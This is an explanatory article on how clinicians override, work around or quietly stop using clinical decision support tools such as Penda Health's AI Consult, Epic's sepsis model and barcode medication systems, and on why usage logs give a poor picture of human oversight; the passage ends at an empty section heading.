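# How Clinicians Quietly Bypass AI Tools, and What It Shows About Human Oversight

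## Decision support, overrides and human oversight

A clinical decision support tool is software that gives a clinician advice or a warning about a particular patient. Some tools check a new prescription against the patient's other drugs and allergies. Others estimate the risk of a dangerous infection or give written comments on a whole consultation. Clinics and hospitals generally use these tools on the understanding that a trained person will read the advice and make the decision. In practice, that person often skips the advice, or reads it and does something else, without telling anyone.

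This fictional visit to a Nairobi clinic illustrates a real mistake made by AI Consult, a tool built on one of OpenAI's language models. A woman comes in with a cough and a runny nose. The clinical officer (in Kenya, a licensed clinician with three years of training and a year's internship) measures her blood oxygen at 95%, types up the findings and presses a button for advice. AI Consult flags the oxygen reading as abnormal and suggests referring her to hospital. But Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and 95% is unremarkable. The officer knows this, disregards the advice, treats her for a cold and sends her home, where she recovers.

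The human check worked for the patient but did nothing to correct the tool, because the officer had no reason to write down that the advice was wrong and no obvious place to do so. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) list the seven fields in the usage logs of that version of AI Consult, which include the date, the clinic, the type of advice requested and an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but no field for the clinician's reasons.

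The clinics' database did keep both the advice and the final notes, so comparing them could show where a clinician had departed from the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, using 1,469 visits between July and September 2024 at Penda Health, the private network that runs the clinics. The misread oxygen level is one of their examples. Their physician reviewers, whom Penda began recruiting four months after the last of those visits, found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of the replies. The clinician had not acted on it in 48 of these cases. In the other 67, it appeared wholly or partly in the final notes, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm. These counts are uncertain because most records had a single reviewer, and a later audit of the gravest cases found that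 many were judgement calls. Even so, clinicians had passed over dozens of doubtful recommendations, and identifying them required a panel of hired physicians.

### Rules, predictive models and language models

A rule-based tool follows rules written by human experts, such as "if the patient takes this drug and the doctor orders that one, show a warning." *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025), a review of how decision support systems reach practice, reports that most have historically worked this way. The merit of this approach is that people can read the rules. Penda had such a tool before AI Consult. From 2019, its record system included decision trees with reminders for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from 40%, the national baseline,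 to over 90%. Other quality work was going on at the same time, so the rise was not due to the reminders alone, and they did not cover the many conditions without a tree.

In a predictive model, a learning algorithm derives the rule from the records of past patients, rather than a person writing it, and the tool uses that rule to compute the current patient's risk. These models are often used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department where nurses receive the alerts and decide whether to pass them on to a physician. They passed on about 55%. Predictive models can find patterns that experts would struggle to put into words, but Peek and colleagues warn that they can also reproduce the errors and biases in the records. Users often cannot see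 how a model arrived at its output.

A language model generates advice as text. Its advice covers a far wider range than a decision tree's, and its errors are stranger. AI Consult sends the visit's notes and written instructions (the prompt) to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the reply. Agweyu and colleagues found a reply that treated "FGC", the clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Clinicians told Obong’o and colleagues that the tool could mistake a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic.

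How a tool can be fixed also depends on its type. An analyst can rewrite a faulty rule. A predictive model may need a different alarm threshold or new training data. With a language model, the clinic can change the prompt, as Penda did repeatedly, but changing the model itself is mostly up to the company that trained it.

### Alerts that interrupt and advice on request

An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until he or she responds, while advice on request appears only when the clinician asks for it. AI Consult has taken both forms. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice when clinicians pressed a button. Over eight months they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, although the share rose from 4% to 47%. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that clinicians did not always have time to read the text, and often felt they did not need it.

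The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background each time the clinician finishes an important field in the record. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The green tick was added late. Korom and colleagues report that without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning appeared.

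Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many excessive or irrelevant alerts that they pay less attention to alerts in general, including correct ones. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where the sepsis alert went off more than twice as often as staff thought desirable, often after they had already recognised the sepsis. Routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* complained of alerts that were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient.

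Interrupting clinicians still has an advantage, because a pop-up that someone has to close can leave a log entry for every warning. If the tool offers an optional button instead, and nobody presses it, the log can show at most that it wasn't pressed.

### Overrides, workarounds, silent non-use and abandonment

An override is a recorded decision to dismiss or act against advice that the tool displayed. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* reports interviews with clinicians about an alert built into the Epic hospital record system. They said they dismissed the alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, but also when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis. In the second case, the alert may well be right but too late to be useful. An override can therefore mean either that the clinician disagreed with the alert or that they were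 already aware of the problem, which is one reason a high override rate does not by itself show that a tool is bad.

A workaround gets the work done while avoiding a step the system was designed to require. The second version of AI Consult comments on a treatment when the clinician types it in, so it is designed for clinicians who type before they treat. Some Penda clinicians were used to writing up their visits afterwards, so their patients could already be collecting the medicine by the time a warning about it appeared.

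Silent non-use means not consulting a tool, or not reading its advice, without recording a reason or telling anyone. Obong'o and colleagues mapped how Penda's clinicians worked with the first version of its tool and found that the earliest decision in a visit was whether to press the button at all. A clinician who found the case familiar might well not press it. Skipping the tool can be a sensible use of ten minutes with a patient, but the researchers suspect that overconfidence is part of the reason, and the log does not distinguish between the two.

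Abandonment is the lasting discontinuation of a tool by a person or institution that had adopted it. Someone who never starts using the tool is a nonadopter. *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2025) describes clinics in Thailand that introduced an AI tool to screen for diabetic eye disease. Poor lighting and weak internet connections hampered the tool and caused delays, and some nurses went back to their old routine.

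The officer in Nairobi does not exactly fit any of these definitions. Reading advice and dismissing it counts as an override only if the software records the dismissal, so what counts depends partly on the log's design.

### Implementation science and the NASSS framework

Implementation science studies how research findings and new technologies get into routine practice, why so many do not, and what helps. One of its frameworks, NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), deals explicitly with failure. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) built it in *Beyond Adoption* from a review of 28 earlier frameworks and from six British technology programmes that they followed for up to three years. Its questions cover seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value and to whom, its intended users, the organisation, the wider setting of policy, money and law, and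 how all of these adapt to one another over time. The difficulties in each domain may be simple, complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (unpredictable and hard to separate into parts). Programmes with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

One hospital trust in the study tried video appointments in three specialties, all using Skype. They lasted in the clinic for young adults with diabetes and in cancer surgery, where they made up about a fifth of follow-up appointments. They were dropped in the clinic for pregnant women with diabetes, where patients typically saw several clinicians and kept their own paper notes, which a clinician on a video call did not have. Schaffernak and colleagues, who interviewed 22 eye-care professionals about AI tools, also found influences on adoption in all seven NASSS domains. People drop tools for reasons that have little to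 do with accuracy, so abandoning a tool is, by itself, poor evidence that its advice was wrong. NASSS helps explain why a technology did or did not take hold, which is a separate question from whether its makers learn anything from the people who stopped using it.

### The two jobs of a human overseer

Human oversight of a tool means both stopping bad outputs before they do damage and reporting them to whoever can fix the system.

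Decisions to deploy AI tools rely heavily on clinicians to stop the tools' mistakes. Penda's leaders felt able to roll out the second version of AI Consult partly because an audit of the first had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases, and partly because clinicians kept every final decision. Obong'o and colleagues similarly conclude from the errors they heard about that people will have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

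Clinicians who notice a fault in a tool also need a way to report it to someone with the power to act. For a time, Penda's clinicians had this. During the first month of the new version, Penda ran online surveys and round-table discussions, and used the feedback to stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not do. Staff sent to watch clinicians at every site found that slow replies were reaching them too late, a fault that had not come up in testing, and the engineers got the average below three seconds. In an anonymous survey at the end of the rollout, one clinician wrote that prescribing an injection produced a red alert even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down. That clinician had presumably acknowledged the alert and carried on. Without the written comment, a tally of unheeded alerts would have shown only that a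 clinician ignored a serious warning, not that the warning may have been at fault.

Several parties are often behind a tool. The developer builds the model or tool, and the deployer puts it to use. OpenAI trained the model behind AI Consult, Penda and the vendor of its record system built the tool around it, and Penda runs it in its clinics. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that early systems in the United States were home-made and that their builders could test and adjust them locally. Vendors now develop most systems and tailor them less to the local setting. These vendors are often not the firms that supply the patient record, so a doctor annoyed by an alert may not know who is responsible for it.

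Safety reports at Penda, as in most such systems, tend to begin with a patient who was harmed or nearly harmed. If a clinician quietly discards a bad recommendation, no patient is injured and probably no one files a report. The tool's record then looks better than it should, which can hide the need to fix the tool.

### How human choices train a model

Developers of language models already use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn human judgement into changes in a model. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, so that it can score answers nobody has looked at. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty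 for changing too much from its original version. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, but the reward model also learns whatever was careless or peculiar in people's choices.

An override only loosely resembles alignment feedback, which is evidence from people about how a model should behave, used to correct or train it. Both can show an expert disagreeing with what a tool proposed, but a rater's only task is to compare two answers, whereas a clinician has a patient to treat and may dismiss a correct alert because a colleague is already dealing with the problem. When a clinician silently doesn't use the tool, there isn't even a pair to compare. Penda built AI Consult on a general model without fine-tuning it, so what clinicians did could change the tool only if a person noticed and edited the prompt or the software around it.

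For a tool's mistake to be corrected, a clinician must respond to it, the response must leave a trace, somebody must read and understand that trace, and whoever controls the rule, the prompt or the model must make the change. If any of these steps fails, the tool stays as it was. In the visit with the oxygen reading, the clinician's response left no trace. The woman went home with the right treatment, but the next clinician to type in 95% could expect the same warning.

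## Why clinicians stop using a tool

A clinician who gets the same mistaken oxygen warning every week has good reason to stop reading it. Clinicians also stop using tools whose advice is sound, sometimes because it arrives after they have made the decision or takes more time to check than it saves. Some doctors stop because they have learned from the tool and no longer need its advice. Use falls in all these cases, but the remedies differ, and the last case may not need one.

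### False alarms

Most alerts for a rare condition can be false even when the tool is fairly accurate. Statisticians call the share of alerts that are right the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition), the sensitivity (the share of those patients whom the tool flags) and the specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves alone):

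PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it, so 40 of its 135 alerts, or about 30%, are correct.

Better sensitivity would hardly change this. Even if the tool caught all 50 cases, only 34% of its alerts would be correct. Raising the specificity to 95% would help more, bringing the share to 46%. With its original sensitivity and specificity, the tool would be correct in about 7% of its alerts on a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis.

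One example is the sepsis model in Epic's hospital record system. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 outside researchers published a test on their own patients. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

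In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each health system can tune on its own patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had switched to the new version while the old one kept running in the background. The researchers compared the two at thresholds where each caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, the new version was right in 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged, and the old one in 7% to 14%. The new version also had a higher AUC, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

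That is an improvement, but most of the alerts are still false. To catch sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Comparing the sites shows the effect of prevalence. The model separated septic patients from the rest best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its specificity was 96%, yet only 20% of the encounters it flagged there were true cases. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% of flagged encounters were true cases despite a lower specificity of 88%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

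Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in shadow mode, logging its output without showing it to clinicians. At a threshold that caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, 11.4% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Definitions of sepsis differ, so some alarms that are false under one definition are correct under another. Of the 198,494 encounters, 2.9% involved sepsis by the definition most common in research, and 1.2% did by one based on American hospital quality reporting.

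In August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, using the second. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic says that clinical studies have found better outcomes with its sepsis model. Better outcomes are compatible with a low PPV, because a tool can speed up treatment for the patients it correctly flags while wasting staff time on many false alarms.

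A low PPV may reflect the hospital's choice of threshold rather than a fault in the model. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal and an unnecessary check may take only a few minutes, so a hospital may reasonably accept several false alarms for each true one. The right threshold also varies between hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second version caught 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Emory used Michigan's threshold, its staff would get many more alerts from the same software.

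### Alert fatigue

False alarms can also make clinicians less attentive to correct alerts, but researchers have rarely specified how to tell when this alert fatigue has begun.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported on alerts to clinicians. Only one review contained a working definition of fatigue, and it used the number of alerts, a possible cause of fatigue, as a stand-in for fatigue itself. The reviews more often reported the override rate, which is also a flawed measure because clinicians dismiss alerts for many reasons, including good ones.

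Ray and colleagues suggest comparing how often clinicians override different types of alert. A clinician who has stopped paying attention should dismiss all types at similar rates, but in one study they discuss, the rates differed considerably. Alerts about interactions between drugs had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though not the highest override rate overall. To Ray and colleagues, this seems less like fatigue than like clinicians underestimating a particular danger, perhaps because of how the designers presented it. Making the interaction alerts more selective, the usual answer to fatigue, could therefore remove some that patients need. Stating more plainly how severe the interaction is might work better.

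They propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall, from an established baseline, in the rate of appropriate responses. This is closer to what people mean by the term, because it requires both a decline over time and mistaken responses. It would also be hard for a hospital to apply, because the hospital would need to start measuring when the tool is new and have someone judge which responses were appropriate. Only three of the 22 reviews reported any figure on whether overrides were appropriate.

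Better accuracy may not relieve the strain. The opinion essay *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. If that holds generally, a hospital could improve its model and still lose users if it adds alerts faster than it removes false ones.

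### Opacity and the cost of checking

When an alert comes without an explanation, the clinician has to work out the reason for it. If software circles a spot on a scan without indicating what it detected, the radiologist has to return to the original images and examine that spot. For a radiologist who has already read the scan, the tool adds a second reading.

*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms made extra work for radiologists at a large public hospital in Brisbane. Their department had bought a commercial tool, approved by the Australian regulator, that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. A trainee said that it marked things that were not nodules (small lumps in the lung), which meant going back through the images. A consultant complained that it had circled faeces in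 a bend of the colon. Another said that the tool slowed the work down because "you have to verify each little dot."

A false mark took up time even when the radiologist could see at a glance that it was probably wrong. A consultant explained that radiologists feel legally bound to review whatever appears on the screen, and a trainee wondered whether the radiologist or the vendor would be liable for the software's mistakes.

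Checking a tool's results is worth the trouble only if the tool finds enough that the clinician would otherwise miss. It did not for one consultant, who had usually written the report before opening the results and seldom changed it afterwards. Others liked having a last check on complicated scans with many findings. They all used the same software, so its value depended partly on when radiologists looked at the results and how much they had already noticed on the scan.

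Modi calls this effort "verification work" and argues that ordinary productivity measures often miss it. Hospitals sometimes make it compulsory. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimated about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente responded that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

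### Bad timing and poor fit with the work

Naicker and colleagues conducted 43 interviews in Brisbane, from a year before the radiology tool arrived to a year after. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and informally reported good experiences. The full rollout went less well. Staff recalled a single meeting about it, and one radiographer said most radiographers never heard about it. The software added extra sets of images to the end of each scan, in an order that varied between scanners, and sometimes the results were missing. One consultant began holding finished reports for several hours before signing them, in case more of the tool's output arrived.

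A perfectly accurate model would have caused the same delay. But the interviews suggest that false findings and poor connections between computer systems were hard for anyone to separate. The researchers classed both as technological barriers, which made up 56% of the barriers that staff raised during the rollout.

Mistrust lasted after some of the connection problems eased, and Naicker and colleagues conclude that bad first impressions continued to limit use even after the hospital had dealt with technical faults. A low usage figure may therefore reflect faults that have since been fixed. The study covers one department and has no usage logs, so it can show why some radiologists said they stopped using the tool, but not how many stopped.

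Timing and fit also counted against the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. UC Davis Health in California introduced it in a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics and often led to nothing. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that those vital signs change late in such a stroke, after slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient, neither of which the sensor measured.

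The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe said nurses were already noticing the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over the monitors it already had. Neither Beebe nor the hospital said that the sensor measured anything incorrectly, so it may have worked as designed and still been useless on that unit.

Equipment problems can stop clinicians from using a tool before they can judge its advice. Schaffernak and colleagues interviewed an eye doctor whose retinal camera ran on Windows XP and could not take updates, so staff had to transfer every image by hand. Another worked in a university hospital department that had been without an internet connection for eight months.

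Sometimes the problem is the treatment that hospital protocol requires after an alert. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with very low blood pressure whose record showed a sepsis flag. Protocol was to give intravenous fluids immediately. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, feared that her failing kidneys could not cope with the fluid, and refused the charge nurse's order to give it. A doctor stepped in and prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case. If Hart's account is right, the patient may well have had sepsis, but the automatic response did not account for her kidneys. Retraining the model to recognise sepsis better would not have fixed that mistake.

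### How the reasons change over time

Clinicians' complaints depend on how long they have had the tool. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers on hospital tools by how long after a tool's introduction the data were collected.

In the first six months after implementation, clinicians struggled to see how a tool worked, lacked instructions and found that it slowed them down. Between seven and twelve months, they began to distrust the data that went into it, and some reported delays in care and new kinds of error. Newton and colleagues think clinicians need experience to spot such problems. In studies from years two to five, clinicians often weighed the advice against their own judgement and rejected advice that did not fit. Workarounds for a tool's limitations appeared mainly in studies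 done at five years or later.

The review cannot show that any group of clinicians went through this sequence, plausible as it is, because the early and late studies mostly concern different tools in different hospitals. Only six studies cover years two to five, and only eleven cover later years. Seven of those eleven involve alerts that interrupt the user, so the workarounds may have more to do with interruption than with how long the tool had been in use. The later studies also cannot include tools that hospitals had already dropped. Only 13 of the 67 papers evaluated AI systems, and most of the others were about tools with written rules. The reviewers excluded another 196 papers that did not report how long the tool had been used.

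Two of the studies show that a tool can stop fitting clinicians' work even when nobody has changed the tool. Changes to the hospital's other computer systems disrupted how clinicians used it, about a year after its introduction in one study and more than five years after in the other. If use fell at that point, the tool's own version history would not explain why.

### When the tool has done its job

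Doctors may also stop using a tool because it worked. Many patients keep taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, after they no longer need them. A German tool, arriba-PPI, helps general practitioners discuss stopping these drugs with patients. The doctor enters the patient's details, and a traffic light shows whether stopping is reasonable (green), possible (amber) or inadvisable (red). In a randomised trial, practices with the tool had reduced prescribed doses by 22.3% after six months compared with practices without it.

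*GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* (Kornder, Bücker and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 of the 80 doctors who had received the tool. Most had stopped using it after the study period. One doctor had by then seen the patients concerned and now kept the criteria in mind. Several others found little new in the tool once they had absorbed its main message. For these doctors, disuse seems to be a sign that they had learned from the tool.

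Other doctors in the same study stopped because they lacked time or suitable patients, or because nobody reinstalled the tool after a licence renewal. One said the practice already asked all of the tool's questions, and had used it only for the trial. That doctor never needed the tool, so any error was in choosing whom to give it to.

It is unclear how far to believe the doctors who said they had learned the lesson. The trial measured prescribing at six months. The interviews took place between three weeks and ten months later, lasted 5 to 18 minutes, and relied on the doctors' own word. The best evidence would be whether the doses they prescribed stayed low after they stopped opening the tool. Even if they did, the tool might not be the only cause, because the doctors also received training, which Kornder and colleagues think may have mattered at least as much.

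The benign explanation also fits some tools better than others. Doctors can memorise when a patient no longer needs an acid-reducing drug. Knowing what a tool will show is a weaker reason to ignore a sepsis model, because nobody can memorise how it combines laboratory results, vital signs and past diagnoses into a new score every 15 minutes. AI Consult, which Penda's clinicians could skip in familiar cases, falls between the two.

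Clinicians can be too confident in their own judgment or in the tool. One eye doctor told Schaffernak and colleagues that AI was unnecessary for reading an image because a doctor could see the same things. Another doctor, who used such a tool, said it sometimes picked up details invisible to the naked eye. But this doctor had also overruled it several times for patients' safety, including when it advised against treatment because it had failed to recognise a disease.

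### Faulty model, faulty deployment or no fault

Most of the reasons clinicians give for no longer using a tool do not identify the underlying cause. Frequent false alarms, for instance, may result from a poor model, a badly chosen threshold or the rarity of the disease. The table lists what would help to identify the cause.

| Why clinicians stop | Where the fault may lie | Evidence that would help |
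|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are false | The model, if it ranks patients poorly; the deployment, if the threshold does not suit local patients; neither, if the disease is rare and a missed case is dangerous | A test on local patients at several thresholds |
| Advice takes too long to check | The model, if it is often wrong or gives no usable reasons; the deployment, if hospital rules demand a response to every mark | Time spent checking, set against findings that clinicians had missed |
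| Advice arrives late or in the wrong place | Usually the deployment; the model, if it depends on signs that appear late | The times of the advice and of the decision |
| Clinicians remember an earlier version | A fault that the developer or hospital may have fixed | A new trial with clinicians who have not used the tool |
| Clinicians have learned what it teaches | No fault | Whether good care continues without the tool |

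Usage figures don't show why clinicians stop using a tool. Doctors at two practices might both open a prescribing tool in 40% of relevant visits in January and 10% in June, at one practice because they have learned the guideline and at the other because they are tired of typing in the patient's details. The difference would show only in their prescriptions.

High use is just as hard to interpret. Some of the German doctors used arriba-PPI only because the trial required it, and Mitchell's colleagues had to evaluate every alert whatever they thought of it. A developer who looks only at usage could therefore retrain a model that was working well, or leave a bad one in place because hospital policy makes people use it.

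## How clinicians bypass a tool and what the logs record

Most clinical software automatically logs what appears on the screen and what the user clicks or types in response. Clinicians can bypass a tool without adding anything to its log, and some of their methods produce entries that look exactly like proper use. Anyone studying how clinicians treat a tool will probably still start with its log, because reading one is much cheaper than sending someone to watch a ward.

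The table orders behaviours by how much of a trace they leave, from the fullest to almost none. Accepting advice without checking it comes last because it bypasses the human check rather than the tool. The middle column applies to logs that store alerts, clicks and stated reasons. Many logs store less, including the first version of AI Consult's log.

| What the clinician does | What the log shows | What a developer might wrongly infer |
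|---|---|---|
| Overrides an alert and gives the real reason | The alert, the override and the reason | The alert was wrong, though the reason may be a torn label or a flat battery |
| Overrides an alert and gives a reason that explains little | The same, with an uninformative reason | The most common menu choice is the most common problem |
| Acknowledges an alert without reading it | An alert displayed and closed | The clinician considered the warning and decided against it |
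| Never opens the advice | At most, an unopened message | The clinician did not need it |
| Enters data late, or in a way that keeps the tool from interfering | An ordinary visit or a successful check | The check took place as designed and found nothing wrong |
| Uses another tool instead | Nothing, or a fall in use | The clinician decided without software |
| Steers patients away from the tool | No record of those patients | The tool reached everyone who was eligible |
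| Switches off the tool, or only its alarm | A last date of use, or alarms that nobody heard | The clinician had no more suitable patients, or heard every alarm |
| Accepts the advice without checking it | The same entry as considered agreement | An expert examined the advice and endorsed it |

### Overrides and the reasons nurses gave

Nurses in many hospitals scan a bar code on each medicine and another on the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The software compares both with the doctor's orders and warns the nurse if something does not match. A nurse who goes ahead anyway has to choose a reason from a menu or type one in.

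Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed them, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, including chewed wristbands, computer carts too big for the patient's room, and bar codes covered by a sticker reminding nurses to scan them.

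Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. In these logs, an override meant any dose recorded without a confirming scan, whether the nurse had dismissed a warning about a wrong dose or had a broken scanner. The figures therefore don't measure how often nurses disagreed with the software.

The stated reasons should have distinguished those two nurses, but they were often too vague. For 24,620 (77%) of the 31,772 medicine overrides that the researchers could classify, the only explanation was that the code would not scan. This was probably true, but it did not identify whether the label, the scanner or the software was at fault, and a nurse who had not tried to scan could easily have given the same reason. The logs cannot show how often that happened.

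The reasons for overriding the patient check were more useful. In 3,631 of 6,035 cases the wristband was missing or unreadable, which a hospital can address. In another 1,334 the equipment had failed, sometimes because of a flat battery. The log recorded the immediate cause of these overrides but not the underlying one. Staff who had seen batteries die kept them charging all the time, which wore them out faster, and one hospital group eventually replaced all its batteries.

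Even a truthful and specific reason for an override can mislead a developer who treats every override as evidence that the alert was wrong. In one example, the pharmacy sent a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order, and the nurse gave half of it. The nurse was right to carry on, even though the software had correctly flagged a mismatch caused by what the pharmacy sent.

Override rates also leave out the alerts that worked. In the year to May 2007, the four hospitals logged 23,828 mismatch alerts after which the user apparently switched to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding. That is nearly four for every 1,000 scans, but some of those alerts may have caught very serious mistakes.

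### Alerts closed unread and advice never opened

When clinicians have to close an alert before continuing, as with AI Consult's red warnings, the log records that they closed it but not whether they read it.

Koppel and colleagues' bar-code study found a close parallel in the second check that hospitals often require for high-risk medicines, in which another nurse confirms the name, dose and patient. The second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking at the medicine. The record then shows two names, and anyone reviewing it later would assume the dose was safer than one with a single name.

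Clinicians can also fail to open advice because the screen doesn't show that it is there. One of the bar-code systems could not fit all the instructions for a medicine on one screen, so nurses had to click an icon for the rest. The icon looked the same whether or not there were more instructions, so nurses missed information. A developer counting clicks might have concluded that the nurses didn't need the extra instructions.

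Clinicians may also leave a tool unopened because of their experience with a different one. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and others at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Epic's sepsis model came up as an example of how a tool with too little local testing can reduce clinicians' trust both in it and in later tools. The developer of a later tool would then see low use from the first day, and might look for a fault in that tool rather than the earlier one.

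Selective use is easier to see with AI scribes. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note. It gives no advice, so it is not a decision support tool, but doctors are just as free to leave it off. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 doctors for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* about a three-month pilot at Stanford that began in November 2023. Nine had used the scribe more than 70% of the time, six between 30% and 70%, and five less than 30%, while two had dropped out. The researchers deliberately recruited doctors with different levels of use, so these numbers don't show how common each level was among the 50 doctors eligible for interview.

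The doctors left it off for different reasons. One did not use it when an interpreter was present. Another kept forgetting to bring the phone it ran on. A third could tell that certain patients would produce "a massive block of text" and preferred to type a short note. In rare cases the patient did not want it. A usage log would show all of these as visits with no recording. Better handling of other languages might persuade the first doctor to use the tool in interpreted visits, but it would not help the second remember the phone.

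Use was also a poor guide to what doctors thought of the scribe's accuracy. Of 33 comments on accuracy, 28 were negative, but 16 of 19 comments about using the scribe in future were positive. Many doctors evidently thought a draft with mistakes was still worth having.

### Successful checks that never happened

A workaround can leave a better-looking record than an honest override. Koppel and colleagues found nurses scanning copies of patients' bar codes instead of the wristbands. The copies were on desks, doorframes, medicine cupboards and carts, and some nurses wore several on their sleeves. The log records each scan as a successful identification of the right patient, and would do so even if the nurse were standing next to the wrong bed.

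Other records were false in smaller ways. Nurses who needed two tablets sometimes scanned one packet twice, assuming the second was identical. Some recorded a dose as given before the patient swallowed it. A nurse might scan a 10 mg syringe of morphine, give the 4 mg the doctor ordered and leave the record at 10 mg, because changing it took several extra steps. Others gave the medicine first, threw away the packaging and filled in the record afterwards, so no mismatch alert could appear. Penda clinicians who write up their notes after the visit lose the benefit of AI Consult's warnings in much the same way.

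Suppose two nurses each have a patient with a torn wristband. The first overrides the check and types in the reason. The second scans a copy of the wristband taped to the doorframe. The log records an exception for the first nurse and a success for the second, although only the first has reported the problem. A hospital that set a target for fewer overrides might get more copies. Koppel and colleagues doubt that more rules would help, and argue that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it.

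Some workarounds make the software look better than it is. One Stanford doctor dictated a one-line introduction before going into the room, because otherwise the AI scribe might get the patient's pronouns wrong. Anyone who saw only the finished notes would think the scribe handled pronouns well.

Researchers found many of these habits only through direct observation. The nurses whom Koppel and colleagues followed knew they were being watched, which if anything should have made them more careful. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, which reduces that effect. The weakness has persisted beyond the early equipment. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, reports that a poor fit with clinical work can still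 easily undermine the gains in accuracy.

### Turning to an outside tool

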